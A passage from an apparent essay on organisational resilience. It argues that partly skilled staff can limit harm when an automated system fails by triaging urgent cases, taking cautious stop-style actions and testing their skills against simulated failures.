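People can prevent most of the harm without performing as well as the model. Suppose 100 cases are waiting, ten of them urgent, and a partly skilled team can handle only 20. If the team takes cases at random, it will reach two of the urgent ones on average. If it can recognise eight of the ten and deal with those first, it will reach all eight while still handling only 20 cases. Recognising an urgent case often takes less skill than resolving it, and is easier to maintain with practice. NATS relied on this kind of sorting in 2023, when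 it gave priority to aircraft already in the air.

This reply works only if partly skilled people know the limits of their ability. In the German hospital experiment, even some trained nurses kept acting on false readings. Less skilled staff therefore need a short list of actions that are safe even if the staff have misunderstood the situation, such as holding a payment, stopping a machine or sending a patient to a doctor. Anything else should wait for the expert reserve.

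Partial skill is worth keeping where staff have minutes or hours to respond, some cases matter much more than others, and a cautious action does little damage. It is of little use where harm follows within seconds or where stopping is itself dangerous. An organisation can find out which applies to a given function by testing staff on a realistic simulated failure and comparing their results with what would have happened if everyone had pressed stop. If stopping would have done less harm, the plan should be to stop.
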